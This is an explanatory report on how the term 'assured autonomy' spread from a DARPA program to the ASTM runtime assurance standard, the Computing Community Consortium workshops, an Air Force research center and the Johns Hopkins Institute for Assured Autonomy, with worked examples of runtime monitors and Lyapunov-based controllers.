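Runtime assurance has a technical standard, ASTM F3269, which the standards organization ASTM International first approved in 2017. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*, dealt with drones containing "complex functions," meaning parts that designers had not developed under the usual aviation rules. Cofer's team based its design for DARPA on that edition. Cofer also cites a 2013 Air Force study of runtime assurance whose writers include Koutsoukos of Vanderbilt and two of the University of Pennsylvania researchers who later worked with Ruchkin. So DARPA's program drew on existing runtime assurance methods and on people who had already worked on them.

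The current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues from the Federal Aviation Administration, Boeing, the German Aerospace Center and elsewhere explained the reasons for the revision. The standard is still meant mainly for drones but allows for use on crewed aircraft, and it lists machine learning among the functions it covers. The design has the parts of Simplex plus an "input manager," which checks incoming data before the monitor or the backup can use it. The manager might reject a compass reading above 360 degrees or compare several sensors. Comparing sensors would help with the faulty distance sensor in the braking example if a second sensor disagreed with it.

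Several of its rules match problems described above:

- **Timing.** Designers must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The extra 2 meters in the braking example are a small case of this.
- **Coverage.** Designers must work out where the monitor can detect trouble and where the backup can recover from it, and use the system only where both are true. If a drone's backup is to land immediately, and that is safe only over open ground, then the drone has to stay over open ground.
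- **False alarms.** Designers should set an acceptable rate. The standard does not give a figure.
- **Switching.** Designers should prevent the system from flipping rapidly between the learned controller and the backup.
- **Poor design.** Designers should not use runtime assurance as an excuse for a badly made complex function.

The monitor, switch and backup must meet the level of assurance that the aircraft's safety assessment requires. The complex function does not have to meet that level, and its developers can update it after certification with less need for new approval. This is useful when the function is a neural network that they expect to retrain.

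A standard of this kind covers how to arrange the parts, but not how to prove that a particular monitor works. ASTM noted in 2021 that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, December 2025) still described gaps to close before AI-based autonomous systems could reach the level of integrity that engineers expect of conventional safety-critical systems.

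## What did the computing community's workshops and roadmap make of the idea?

The workshops and roadmap made the idea much broader. DARPA had used the name for tools that help engineers argue that a vehicle with learned components will navigate safely. Between October 2019 and July 2020, computer scientists, federal officials and others met at three workshops and applied the name to almost everything that could go wrong when autonomous systems enter society, including invasions of privacy and lost jobs. The organizers also asked research sponsors to create a network of institutes to work on these problems, but there is no sign that anyone did.

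### Who asked for the workshops

The Computing Community Consortium (CCC), part of the Computing Research Association (CRA), ran the series. CCC says its goal is to help computing researchers agree on ambitious visions and then work with funders to turn those visions into funding initiatives. So the series was meant from the start, in part, to influence how agencies spend money.

Ufuk Topcu of the University of Texas at Austin, who chaired the workshops, says the request for them came from two working groups of the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), through which federal agencies coordinate their computing research. One group deals with robots and autonomous systems, and the other with networked physical systems, which include cyber-physical systems. In a supplement to the president's budget for fiscal 2021, NITRD wrote that the workshops were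 meant to identify the challenges, the research needed to overcome them, and "the gaps in support for the needed R&D." It listed seven agencies as taking part in this activity. DARPA was not one of them, although it belonged to the networked physical systems group.

The participants first met in Arlington, Virginia, on October 16 and 17, 2019, to discuss what makes autonomous systems hard to assure. CRA's *Assured Autonomy Workshop #1* lists the application areas as mobility, defense, medicine, civilian infrastructure and space. They met again in Phoenix in February 2020 to look for existing research that could help, according to CRA's *Assured Autonomy Workshop #2*. They held the last workshop online on July 29, 2020, because of the pandemic. CRA's *Assured Autonomy #3* shows that they spent most of that day on draft findings and recommendations, and that the program also included a session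 on assured autonomy after COVID-19.

More than 100 people contributed, according to CRA's *Assured Autonomy Workshop Report Released* (2020). The final report lists 75 workshop participants, and the others may have joined the organizers' separate panels. The 75 include people from NASA, the armed services, the Department of Transportation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a Boston hospital, but none is listed under DARPA.

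### What each panel meant by the name

The organizers seem to have asked several panels at the first workshop how they interpreted "assured autonomy." The answers, recorded in panel summaries by Humphrey and colleagues and in CCC staff notes, have little in common.

Members of the certification panel thought it was less important to define autonomy exactly than to recognize that existing certification practices did not fit it. Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace took assurance in aviation to mean complying with air regulations by methods that regulators accept. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University was more interested in what such methods might miss. He described an image-recognition network that had trouble detecting construction workers, children standing next to adults, and people in khaki pants, because it associated vertical brown shapes with trees.

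Howard Shrobe of MIT, speaking for the security panel, came closest to a common definition. He tentatively defined assured autonomy as the expectation that a system trusted to make its own decisions will, with high probability, do what people expect, and that it can explain those decisions. He added that a secure system behaves as designed even under attack. Security is therefore necessary for assured autonomy but does not guarantee it. His example was a car whose entertainment system is connected to its controls, which makes remote maintenance easy but also allows a flaw in the entertainment system to affect the driving.

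Shrobe's definition sensibly requires high probability instead of certainty. But it relies on an expectation without specifying what evidence should support it, and people can have bad reasons for expecting a machine to behave well. It also requires the machine to explain itself. DARPA had developed its program from earlier work on explanation, but then made evidence of safety the goal.

The panel on human-system integration objected to the word "autonomy" because it suggests independence. Matthew Johnson put the objection as "No autonomy is an island." The panelists argued that the more a machine does for itself, the more it needs to coordinate with people.

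Julian Goldman of Massachusetts General Hospital, speaking on another panel, gave an example of why this matters. A patient presses a button to receive a painkiller, and a nurse at a desk monitors the patient's blood oxygen. The alarm often goes off because the patient has gripped the bed or a phone. When a relative presses the button while the patient is asleep, the nurse, used to false alarms, takes too long to come, and the patient dies of an overdose. Goldman proposed monitoring two signals and having the pump stop itself and call the nurse when both are abnormal. Testing the pump alone would not reveal the problem, because it lies in how the nurse has learned to respond to alarms.

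The mobility panel discussed public acceptance, regulation, ethics, and the difference between traffic rules and how people drive. Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn showed a video of a driverless car in Singapore that had to cross a solid line to get around an illegally parked vehicle. She concluded that engineers need a ranking of the rules for when a car can't obey them all.

In a breakout group, Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas warned that they were in danger of taking on too broad a problem and suggested picking one representative case, such as anesthesia. Ashley Llorens of Johns Hopkins University read out a dictionary definition of assurance, the same one Neema had put on a slide in 2017. Koopman asked whether a machine with a tightly constrained task was autonomous at all. The group recorded the definition of autonomy and its uncertain scope as challenges.

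DARPA's program, which had been running for about a year and a half, comes up only twice in the notes. The certification panel cited it as an example of defense research on new approaches. Cofer, whose team worked on it, said it covered mathematical proof and new ways to generate and measure tests. An older DARPA program on protecting military vehicles from hackers got considerably more discussion.

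### The October 2020 report

Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) published the outcome as *Assured Autonomy: Path Toward Living With Autonomous Systems We Can Trust*. They wrote that assured autonomy is about "understanding and mitigating risks of operating autonomous systems in our society."

This differs from DARPA's usage in substance as well as length. Neema wanted evidence for claims about a particular machine, while Topcu and colleagues started from the risks that such machines pose to everyone. Those risks can remain even if each machine does exactly what its designers promised. Topcu and colleagues also warned that requiring too much assurance could stifle innovation and leave society less prepared for future shocks.

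The thirteen findings fall into four groups:

| Subject | Findings |
|---|---|
| The basic premise | No good can come from autonomy without proper assurance |
| Engineering | Autonomous systems have many kinds of vulnerability; open environments make the technical problems harder; assurance depends on context and has to be renewed; it needs a major rethink; researchers need ways to measure progress |
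| People and society | Autonomy should strengthen human abilities; it is a social and economic opportunity as well as a challenge; it will affect people unevenly |
| Organizing the work | Research must cross disciplines; stakeholders need stronger connections; education must change; the country needs a research strategy |

The premise is overstated. At the first workshop, the certification panel had pointed out that keeping autonomous systems out of use can also lead to deaths. Its example was preventable medical errors, which by one estimate kill 210,000 to 440,000 Americans a year. Goldman called the data "very soft," but a machine that prevented even a small share of those deaths would do some good, even if the evidence for the machine was incomplete. In the text under the heading, Topcu and colleagues made the milder claim that a lack of assurance could cancel out the benefits.

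The engineering findings are close to DARPA's ideas. Because a learning system changes while it runs, Topcu and colleagues wanted engineers to "design, provisionally verify, continually re-validate the assumptions, and continually iterate the design." This describes continual assurance without using the term. They expected proof to work for a vehicle's control software but thought evidence about neural networks used for perception would have to be statistical. They therefore called for ways to combine different kinds of guarantee into one for the whole system, much as Neema had.

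Topcu and colleagues went further than DARPA on security. Early in its program, DARPA had changed its description of the environments from "adversarial" to "uncertain", whereas Topcu and colleagues devoted a chapter to deliberate attacks. An attacker can corrupt the training data, show the network a picture designed to fool it, or exploit a flaw in one of the many software libraries from other developers that a learning system depends on. They concluded that attackers still had the advantage, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness.

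The remaining chapters take up subjects that were not part of DARPA's program:

- **Privacy.** Cars that share data can warn each other about hidden pedestrians, but the same data may reveal where people go. Topcu and colleagues wanted designers to weigh such conflicts openly instead of treating privacy as a separate requirement.
- **Ethics.** Engineers should state the values behind a design and turn them into requirements early on. The existing ethical principles for autonomous systems, from governments and companies among others, were often fragmented.
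- **Social effects.** The report distinguishes harms, violations of legal rights, benefits, and offenses against custom. Driverless trucks might make highways safer and violate nobody's rights, yet still harm truck drivers and their families.
- **Education.** In a survey on aerospace autonomy with 132 responses, academics rated machine learning as the most important topic. Respondents from industry and government considered safety, cybersecurity, system integration and certification more pressing, and only 30% of them were confident that new hires were prepared.
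- **Governance.** Officials have to decide who is liable when a person and a machine jointly cause an accident. They also face a dilemma over certification, since nobody should deploy these systems widely without assurance, but complete assurance requires wide deployment. Topcu and colleagues hoped that regulators could resolve it by taking calculated risks.

### Did the wider meaning help?

The best argument for widening the name is that engineers have to make non-technical choices to write a specification. A verifier can check whether Wongpiromsarn's car ever crosses a solid line, but somebody has to decide when crossing it is acceptable. Somebody also has to decide how safe the car must be. Humphreys told the first workshop that Elon Musk wanted self-driving cars to be twice as reliable as human drivers, Ford 100 times and Intel's Mobileye 1,000 times. An assurance case showing only that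 a car met Musk's standard would fail Ford's, even if all its evidence was sound.

A narrow definition can also leave out the machine's purpose. Topcu and colleagues described recycling plants, where waste sorters are injured at twice the industry average. So far, robots could do only the tasks that were already easiest and safest for people. Even if an engineer proved that such a robot never hits anyone, the plant could still leave its most dangerous work to humans.

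Others at Topcu's university also called for a wider group of experts. The Oden Institute's *More Voices Needed to Design Autonomous Systems 'We Can Trust'* (2020) quotes Art Markman of the College of Liberal Arts, who argued that including the humanities and social sciences was crucial for avoiding unintended consequences. The article criticizes leaving the technology's direction almost exclusively to scientists and engineers.

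But the definition is so wide that it seems to cover almost any problem with autonomous systems. The report discusses whether driverless cars would encourage people to travel more and use more energy. It also considers using existing cameras in buildings to spot people with fevers and trace their contacts through facial recognition. In that example, "assurance" means convincing citizens that their data are secure and private. This is a serious concern, but it has almost nothing in common with showing that an aircraft will stay on a runway. In later slides, Topcu calls for systems that are "safe, secure, dependable, privacy-preserving, fair, equitable, accountable, and ethical," goals that would apply to almost any technology.

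The breadth also makes progress difficult to judge. Topcu and colleagues asked for new benchmarks and a catalog of existing capabilities but did not propose any measures themselves. Neema's numerical targets were only illustrations, but they at least showed research teams what improvement would look like. The CCC's advice that researchers should embrace "the interdependency between the challenges" does not include a target.

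So the wider view described the problem better but made the term "assured autonomy" less precise. Ethics and policy belong in assured autonomy when they determine what the evidence has to show, as they do for the car in Singapore. The effect of driverless trucks on employment matters too, but evidence about how a truck behaves can't settle that question, and the report gives no reason for including both kinds of question in assured autonomy.

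The breadth may have attracted people who would have ignored a program about vehicle navigation. A hospital doctor and a nuclear regulator came to the first workshop, and someone from OpenAI came to the second. But the CCC offered to pay travel expenses for the second workshop, so attendance alone is weak evidence of how many participants adopted the name.

### "No organized community response"

Topcu and colleagues called assured autonomy a national challenge and wrote that there was "no organized community response" to it and "no national research program searching for answers." Their report never mentions DARPA's program of the same name, which was in its second phase at the time and was paying teams from universities and companies to work on the problem together.

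The omission can't be due to ignorance of the program, because the notes from the first workshop mention it and Cofer attended the first and last workshops. The participants also included two people from an Institute for Assured Autonomy at Johns Hopkins and researchers from a university center that the Air Force funded under the same name, so other parts of a response already existed.

A more charitable reading is that DARPA's program, with its fixed term, limited set of performers and focus on navigation and collision avoidance, was not a coordinated national strategy covering ethics, education and law. Other defense researchers felt that money was short. Signe Redfield of the Naval Research Laboratory told the first workshop that in 2014 a group had identified 26 research challenges in verifying autonomous systems, and that new ones were appearing faster than anyone solved the old ones.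 The group had no funding, and Redfield knew of no big program to address its challenges. Craig Lennon of the Army Research Laboratory agreed that there was no "giant pot of money" for assurance.

These points support the complaint that there was no coordinated approach, but not the claim that there was no national research program, because DARPA is a national agency and was paying for one. Topcu and colleagues would have made a better argument for more funding if they had described that program and explained what it left undone. The sponsors had asked them to look for gaps in support, and the more broadly they defined the subject, the less of it DARPA's program seemed to cover.

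### What happened to the network of institutes

The main recommendation was a "network of institutes on autonomy." The institutes would carry out research together, bring in disciplines that were still little involved, connect universities with industry and government, and give the public and policymakers objective information. Topcu and colleagues did not propose a budget, a number of institutes or a lead agency. They left the details to a working group, which they wanted NITRD and the CRA to set up and support as it campaigned for the network.

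There is no record that either step happened. The next budget supplement, which NITRD (2021) published fourteen months after the report, lists one new working group, on the integrity of information, and notes no other changes. The section on networked physical systems no longer includes the entry for the workshops or the phrase "assured autonomy," which had been part of one of that group's priorities a year earlier. That priority now refers to digital twins and formal methods instead. The group still wanted research on verifying systems that learn while they run, so it seems to have dropped the name without abandoning the problem. The robotics group, which had also asked for the workshops, did not list them in either year.

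Two entries in the 2021 supplement could be mistaken for the proposed network. The National AI Research Institutes cover artificial intelligence in general, and NITRD had already listed them in the previous edition. The Army's research laboratory had an "Autonomy Research Collaboration Network," but the entry doesn't connect it with the workshops or give it the wider social role that Topcu and colleagues had in mind.

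The supplement's section on artificial intelligence does contain the words "Assured Autonomy," as the name of DARPA's program. NITRD lists the program among the government's key efforts to make AI systems safe and secure. The report NITRD had asked for did not give the program that recognition.

Topcu recommended the network again in slides that the Cyber-Physical Systems Virtual Organization files under a 2021 meeting of researchers funded by the National Robotics Initiative, a federal grant program. The next steps listed were modest: "grassroots advocacy" and a question about a possible future edition of the grant program, "Assured autonomy in NRI 4.0?" A year after the workshops, the network still had no sponsor that Topcu could name.

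The CCC soon turned to other topics. After announcing the report in October 2020, it used the "Assured Autonomy" tag on its blog for two podcast episodes about landing spacecraft on Mars and, in May 2021, a video about the future of AI. It announced no progress on the institutes in any of these posts.

It is harder to establish who else has used the report. The known accounts of it come from the CCC, the CRA and the University of Texas, which all helped produce it, so they don't show wider influence. No known call for research proposals or technical standard cites it as a reason for acting.

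The workshops may have been connected to DARPA's program through one person. William Martin of the National Security Agency attended the first workshop, and by May 2022 a William Martin had replaced Neema as the program's leader. A speaker's biography from ICAA, a conference on assured autonomy, describes a Brad Martin who had worked at the same agency and co-chaired the networked physical systems group. These are probably the same person. If so, someone from the circle that requested the workshops later ran the program that the workshops' report had left out.

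## What did universities build under the name?

Universities built two sizable institutions under the name "assured autonomy," and they have little in common. An Air Force center led by the University of Florida studies how drones and satellites can keep working while an enemy jams or deceives them. The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy studies nearly as wide a range of topics as the CCC's workshops covered, from neural networks to public policy. No founding document found so far connects either institution to DARPA's program, although people from both attended the workshops.

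### The Air Force center

On May 22, 2018, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR), which funds basic research, invited universities to compete for the center. Neema had planned for the teams funded by DARPA to start work that month. The center's subject was "Assured Autonomy in Contested Environments." The military calls an environment "contested" when an opponent can interfere there, for example by jamming radio links. HigherGov's *CENTER OF EXCELLENCE* (2018) lists a funding ceiling of $6 million and a closing date in October.

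Florida's team, which included Duke University, the University of Texas at Austin and the University of California, Santa Cruz, was the only winner, according to UC Santa Cruz's *UCSC engineers to participate in research center on autonomous systems*. AFOSR, part of the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), promised $2 million for two years, with options to extend the grant to six years and $6 million. Researchers and officials launched the center in Gainesville, Florida, in May 2019. The Air Force wanted systems that could carry out missions "with verifiable assurances" even when it could not rely on their sensor data and communications (AFRL's *University of Florida set to become home for Air Force research*).

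The center received more money than AFOSR had planned, over $9 million by 2025 according to the University of Florida's *Center Overview*. AFOSR paid half, and the other half came from the parts of AFRL that work on munitions, sensors and space vehicles. Those offices have military uses for the results, so their funding is fairly good evidence of a need that did not depend on DARPA.

The center reports about 500 publications, more than 80 of them from 2024, and about 100 doctoral students. In the 2024 edition of the University of Florida's *Center Overview*, it counted about 420 publications. The center says that it "partially supported" the students, and its budget could hardly have covered more. Its $9 million over six years comes to $1.5 million a year, or about $136,000 for each of the eleven researchers it lists. That is also $18,000 per paper, less than the research behind most engineering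 papers costs. Other grants must have covered much of this work, and other sponsors may count the same papers.

### How a controller can learn safely in flight

The University of Florida's *AFOSR Center of Excellence in Assured Autonomy in Contested Environments* describes six research topics, including controllers that adapt, systems that switch abruptly between modes, and information that arrives late or not at all. Much of the center's research is control theory, the mathematics of keeping a moving system on course.

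A textbook example shows what kind of assurance this mathematics can give. Suppose a drone is trying to fly along a line while a steady wind of unknown strength pushes it sideways at θ meters per second. If x is its distance from the line and u is the sideways speed it commands, then

dx/dt = θ + u

The drone keeps a running estimate of the wind, θ̂, and follows two rules:

u = −kx − θ̂

dθ̂/dt = x

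where k is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The first rule steers the drone toward the line and cancels the estimated wind. The second adjusts the estimate for as long as the drone is off the line. To prove that the rules work together, the engineer defines a quantity that is zero only when the drone is on the line and the estimate is correct:

V = x²/2 + (θ − θ̂)²/2

Substituting the two rules gives dV/dt = −kx². This is never positive, so V never grows, and it shrinks whenever the drone is off the line. The result holds however bad the first estimate was. Engineers call V a Lyapunov function, after the Russian mathematician who introduced the method.

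Florida's researchers do something similar with neural networks. The drone adjusts the many numbers inside a network instead of a single number for the wind, and the network can represent forces that change with speed and position. The center's 2025 list of recent results begins with "Lyapunov-based" networks. The center also reports that it demonstrated a drone flight in summer 2024 with a "fully on-line" deep neural network, meaning one that learned during the flight.

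This differs from the verification that DARPA's teams worked on. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN checks a finished network, and its proof no longer applies if the network changes. A Lyapunov argument covers the learning itself, so the network can keep changing. But the engineer has to assume that the equations of motion have the right form and that the network can represent the unknown force closely enough. The argument also doesn't establish whether a camera has recognized a runway.

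### Jamming, late messages and deliberate attacks

Several of the center's results concern vehicles that sometimes lose their measurements. For example, a drone's position error might double every 10 seconds without a satellite signal and halve every 5 seconds with one. Thirty seconds of jamming would multiply the error by eight, and 15 seconds of signal would bring it back to where it started. The drone could therefore tolerate up to two seconds of jamming for each second of signal, on average. Each gap must also be short enough to keep the error within the drone's clearance. If the error starts at 1 meter and the clearance is 5 meters, the drone can fly without a signal for about 23 seconds at a time. Engineers call the time spent in each mode the dwell time, and the center developed a method for updating it while a vehicle follows a path with intermittent measurements.

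Michael Zavlanos of Duke develops algorithms for groups of robots that must visit places in a certain order, gather data together or keep an area under surveillance. Engineers can state such missions in a precise logical language, but planning them takes an enormous amount of computing when there are many robots. Zavlanos therefore looks for methods that divide the work among the robots, according to the Pratt School of Engineering's *Pajic, Zavlanos Part of the New Air Force Center of Excellence*.

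Miroslav Pajic, also of Duke, leads the research on attacks. His task is to design systems that complete their missions without human supervision even when someone tampers with them. The center also studies how to carry out attacks, because engineers need to know what an attacker can do before claiming that a vehicle can withstand it. Its recent results include a way to deceive drones with false satellite signals that their defenses do not detect, and a way to fool the radar in cars, called MadRadar.

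The sixth topic is secrecy, such as preventing an eavesdropper from working out what a group of drones is trying to do. The center's list for this topic also includes work far removed from vehicles, such as a method for publishing epidemic data without exposing individuals, a method for controlling misinformation, and an attack on underwater data centers that uses sound. The privacy methods may well carry over from epidemics to drones, but these titles alone don't suggest a link to assured autonomy.

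None of the more than 70 recent results on the 2025 list contains the phrase "assured autonomy." The center's director, Warren Dixon, and Matthew Hale, who has since moved to Georgia Tech, did use it for the "Assured Autonomy Seminars" they gave at Auburn University and the University of Illinois, among other places. The researchers seem to use the phrase for the center's program as a whole and to write individual papers in the vocabulary of control theory.

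### How much does this overlap with DARPA's program?

DARPA wanted proofs about learned components before use, monitors during use, and an assurance case that a computer could update. The center works on the first two in its own way but seems to have left out the assurance case.

Ufuk Topcu, a center investigator who later chaired the CCC's workshops, told UT Austin (2019) that his group would study "provably safe adaptation and learning in adversarial environments." This is close to the "safety-aware learning" that Neema had requested. The center's 2024 list also includes a fast way to verify control barrier functions, which are formulas that mark the edge of the safe states and rule out commands that would cross it. Another listed result concerns "uncertified controllers," the problem that Sha's Simplex architecture addresses. The center's attack detectors are also monitors, but they check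 for tampering, while the DARPA teams' monitors mostly checked for unfamiliar conditions such as rain.

Neither the six topics nor the two lists of results include assurance cases. From DARPA's point of view, this is a large omission, because Neema had relied on the assurance case to connect a proof to the monitors that check its assumptions. The center produces work that could be used in an assurance case, but leaves building the case to others.

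The center also kept adversaries as a subject, which DARPA had played down. DARPA had dropped the word "adversarial" by February 2018, but three months later the Air Force gave the center a title that referred to adversaries. Duke and Texas both announced that the center would be the first to study assured autonomy in adversarial environments. This implies that others were already studying it in less adversarial ones. Neither university named them, but DARPA and NASA would both fit.

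None of the announcements from the Air Force, Duke, Texas or Santa Cruz mentions DARPA's program. DARPA's 2020 account of its best demonstrations names none of the center's universities, though it covers only some of the performers. AFOSR probably knew of the program, since DARPA had announced it nine months before the Air Force's call. But the Air Force could have taken the phrase from NASA or from the general vocabulary of military research.

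The center's clearest link is to the CCC's report, which Topcu co-wrote. In May 2019 he described the center as "one of the most visible research efforts at the Air Force." In October 2020 he and his colleagues wrote that there was no organized community response to the challenge of assured autonomy. Yet his own center was already a national effort with four universities, a military sponsor and "assured autonomy" in its name.

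### Was the center renewed?

The center's end date is unclear. AFOSR originally planned for it to run from fiscal 2019 to fiscal 2024 (AFOSR's *Centers of Excellence*). But Duke's share of the grant runs for eight years, from April 1, 2019 to March 31, 2027, which is two years longer than planned (Scholars@Duke's *Center of Excellence*).

The new end date means at least part of the center was still officially active in late 2026, but Duke's record does not explain the date. It would fit a fourth installment, since the Air Force had been funding the center two years at a time, though no announcement of a renewal has turned up. It would also fit an extension without new money, which researchers can request through AFOSR's website to finish their work or spend what remains of the original grant.

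### The Johns Hopkins institute

In 2020, Johns Hopkins University committed $30 million of its own money, from the president's office, to an institute that its engineering school and its Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) would run together. APL is a large research organization outside Baltimore that works mainly for the federal government. The idea came from Anton Dahbura, who directed the university's Information Security Institute, and John Forte, a former APL executive, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Johns Hopkins Institute Works to Assure the Nation’s AI and Autonomous Systems*.

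*The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy* (LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues, 2021) explains the institute's purpose with a story set in 2035. A Baltimore police officer wakes to a household robot, collects a package from a drone and takes pills that report on his blood pressure. An autonomous squad car then takes him to a shooting at the train station, where automatic locks have trapped the gunmen. The article then describes what could have gone wrong. The drone might have mistaken a bedroom window for the porch, criminals might have bought the data from the pills, or the locks might have trapped the victims with the gunmen. The public might also have distrusted the machines so much that nobody ever introduced them.

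DARPA's tools could help with the drone, whose camera misread a scene. They would not help with the stolen medical data or the distrustful public. LaPointe and colleagues wanted all of these in one institute because they thought the usual piecemeal approach would fail. They divided the work into three "pillars":

- **Technology** covers making autonomous systems safe, reliable and resistant to attack.
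- **Ecosystem** covers the way these systems interact with people, older machines and one another.
- **Policy and governance** covers ethics, fairness, privacy and public rules.

The institute had more in common with the CCC's report than with DARPA's program, though it selected its projects before that report appeared.

### The first ten projects

The institute chose ten projects from proposals across the university and gave them $6.5 million over two years, starting in early 2020. That was a little over a fifth of the $30 million. Five projects belonged to the technology pillar, two to the ecosystem pillar and three to policy and governance. Johns Hopkins APL's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Advancing Safety of AI and Autonomous Machines in Society* describes all ten.

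One of them, called RADICS, applied runtime assurance to road traffic. Yair Amir of the engineering school and Tamim Sookoor of APL worked with a simulated highway network in which learning algorithms directed the cars. The algorithms were expected to move traffic efficiently in ordinary conditions, but nobody could be sure how they would behave in situations their training had not covered. A separate program therefore monitored the algorithms and estimated the risk of failure. When it detected or predicted trouble, it handed control to a more traditional system until the danger had passed.

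This is the Simplex architecture on the scale of a city. It suits traffic control better than it suits many vehicles, because traffic engineers can fall back on conventional control methods with a long record. The monitor is the harder part, because a traffic jam can build up over many intersections before any one of them looks unusual. The monitor has to switch to the old system while that system can still handle the traffic. APL's account explains the method but gives no figures for how often the monitor intervened or how well it worked.

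The second project, "Assured Autonomous Vehicle Policy," had very different methods. Two of its four leaders came from the university's school of public health. The team set out to simulate traffic in a Baltimore community under various policies and to survey public opinion. They hoped to produce a framework for making policy and simulation tools that would show officials and residents the likely benefits and harms of driverless cars.

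The project addressed the risk that bad policy and public suspicion would block driverless cars even if the technology worked, so "assured" here no longer describes evidence about a machine. NASA had used the word in a similar way when it made society's confidence part of the last stage of its timetable. The research could still help engineers. Residents might reveal which risks they refuse to accept, and an assurance case for a car in Baltimore would then have to address those risks.

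Among the other projects, VALUES came closest to DARPA's first technical area. It combined physics-based models, networks that continue learning, and mathematical verification, and it used unmanned vehicles for testing. Another project compared successive versions of autonomous software to check whether an update had introduced new failures. This is a practical part of continual assurance, because a machine's old test results may not apply after its software changes.

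| DARPA's idea | Air Force center | Johns Hopkins institute's first projects |
|---|---|---|
| Proof before use | Stability proofs for controllers and for the way they learn | VALUES |
| Monitoring and backup | Attack detection, work on uncertified controllers | RADICS |
| Assurance case updated in operation | None listed | None listed |

Neither institution took up assurance cases, which were meant to connect the other parts of DARPA's program. The teams DARPA funded also produced far fewer tools for assurance cases than for verification, so the universities' omission may be due more to the subject's difficulty, or its limited appeal to academics, than to where they got their ideas.

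### Leadership and outside money

In October 2020, Johns Hopkins University advertised for an executive director of its Institute for Assured Autonomy with "eminence in the field of assured autonomy" (*Executive Director, JHU Institute for Assured Autonomy Bloomberg Distinguished Professor*, 2020). The phrase had been the title of a DARPA program for only three years, so few people could have earned that kind of reputation under it. The university chose James Bellingham, who had spent more than 30 years developing underwater robots. His experience was highly relevant, but his professorship was in "Exploration Robotics," a more familiar kind of title than the institute's (Johns Hopkins APL's *IAA Executive Director Bellingham Joins Johns Hopkins as Bloomberg Distinguished Professor*).

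In May 2022, the National Science Foundation made an award called "From Cybersecurity to Assured Autonomy." It was initially worth about $1.5 million, had grown to $3.35 million by July 2026, and is due to end in April 2028. The award pays for scholarships, whose recipients take courses and seminars and do research in assured autonomy. Afterwards, they must work in government cybersecurity for as long as they held the scholarship.

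This is the best evidence so far of teaching under the name, and the sponsor is a civilian agency. But the award renewed an existing cybersecurity scholarship program at Johns Hopkins, and the students still earn a master's degree in "security informatics." The description in HigherGov's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (Renewal)* also defines assured autonomy as "a new field that merges cybersecurity and artificial intelligence." By that definition, the field would include software that detects intruders on an office network but might not include a proof that an aircraft stays on the runway. The National Science Foundation was paying to train security specialists, and would probably have done so whatever the university called the new courses. This case seems to fall in Rip and Voß's gray zone between new work and relabeled work.

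In 2024 the institute began leading the university's part in the U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 200 organizations that the Department of Commerce had set up to develop standards and practices for safe AI. In its announcement, Johns Hopkins APL described assured autonomy as "a field" that aims to keep autonomous systems safe and effective when their surroundings are hard to predict. The consortium brought the institute into a national discussion about all AI, including systems that don't control vehicles. The announcement lists the consortium's goals and APL's qualifications, but membership alone doesn't show that the institute influenced any standard.

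### The institute in 2025 and 2026

Bellingham was still executive director in December 2025, when he helped open a meeting about people and robots in space (Johns Hopkins APL's *Humans in an Autonomous and Robotic World*). That month the engineering school advertised a part-time assistant job and listed the department as "IAA-Institute for Assured Autonomy." The assistant would coordinate students working on Delineo, which simulates how a pandemic spreads through a community. Dahbura was one of the project's two leaders, and the World Health Organization sponsored it.

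Nothing in Johns Hopkins University's *Research Assistant (Institute for Assured Autonomy)* suggests that the simulator involves an autonomous machine. University institutes often house whatever their senior members are working on, so the fact that a project is based at the institute is only weak evidence that it concerns assured autonomy.

The advertisement also describes the employer as the engineering school's Data Science and AI Institute. The university is building up that institute and adding 150 faculty positions in data science and AI, according to Johns Hopkins University's *Tenure-Track Faculty 2025-2026*. The newer institute's research areas include embodied AI systems, policy and ethics, which overlap with the pillars of the Institute for Assured Autonomy. So the university's largest investment in the subject now has a different name, although the older institute still exists.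 No public figure has turned up for the older institute's research budget in 2025 or 2026, or for how much of its original $30 million remains.

### Did Johns Hopkins take the name from DARPA?

LaPointe and colleagues do not mention DARPA's program, and neither do the university's announcements of the institute. The founding money came from inside the university. But people at Johns Hopkins had opportunities to pick up the name. Ashley Llorens of Johns Hopkins attended the CCC's first workshop in October 2019, before the university announced its $30 million, and other participants discussed DARPA's program there. APL does so much defense research that it probably also followed DARPA's announcements.

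APL later took part in ANSR, DARPA's 2022 program on learning and reasoning, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA launches ANSR program*. This connects the laboratory with DARPA, but ANSR came too late to explain the institute's name. The founders may have borrowed a phrase DARPA had made familiar, but it is just as plausible that they wanted a broad name to suit both computer security and robotics.

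### Other courses and posts

Few other examples have been found. The Keck Institute for Space Studies at the California Institute of Technology used a variant of the phrase in the title of a morning course, "Assuring Autonomous Space Explorers We've Yet to Trust," scheduled for October 20, 2026, and open to any interested researcher or student (KISS's *Too Distant, Too Uncertain, Too Unforgiving*). Johns Hopkins also sponsored a conference under the name "assured autonomy."

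Even the University of Florida does not use the name for all its related work. The Air Force gave researchers there $3.5 million for another center whose work applies to drones and self-driving cars, and they chose a title about "compositional analyses" instead (University of Florida's *Drones and Decisions*). Other universities may use "assured autonomy" in courses or job titles that are hard to find from outside, but no degree with that title has turned up.

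## Do researchers meet and publish under the name?

The small International Conference on Assured Autonomy (ICAA) took place in 2022, 2023 and 2024 and produced 56 papers, half of which had an author from Johns Hopkins or Vanderbilt. Much of the research DARPA funded appeared at older conferences instead, under titles that don't contain the phrase "assured autonomy."

### How the conference began

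Johns Hopkins held an internal conference in 2019. In 2022, the university's Institute for Assured Autonomy and APL opened it to outsiders in partnership with the engineering society IEEE, according to APL. Cara LaPointe, co-director of the institute, called assured autonomy "still a relatively new concept" and complained that the people working on its different aspects were cut off from one another. She hoped the conference would bring them together, so its first public edition is not evidence that a community already existed.

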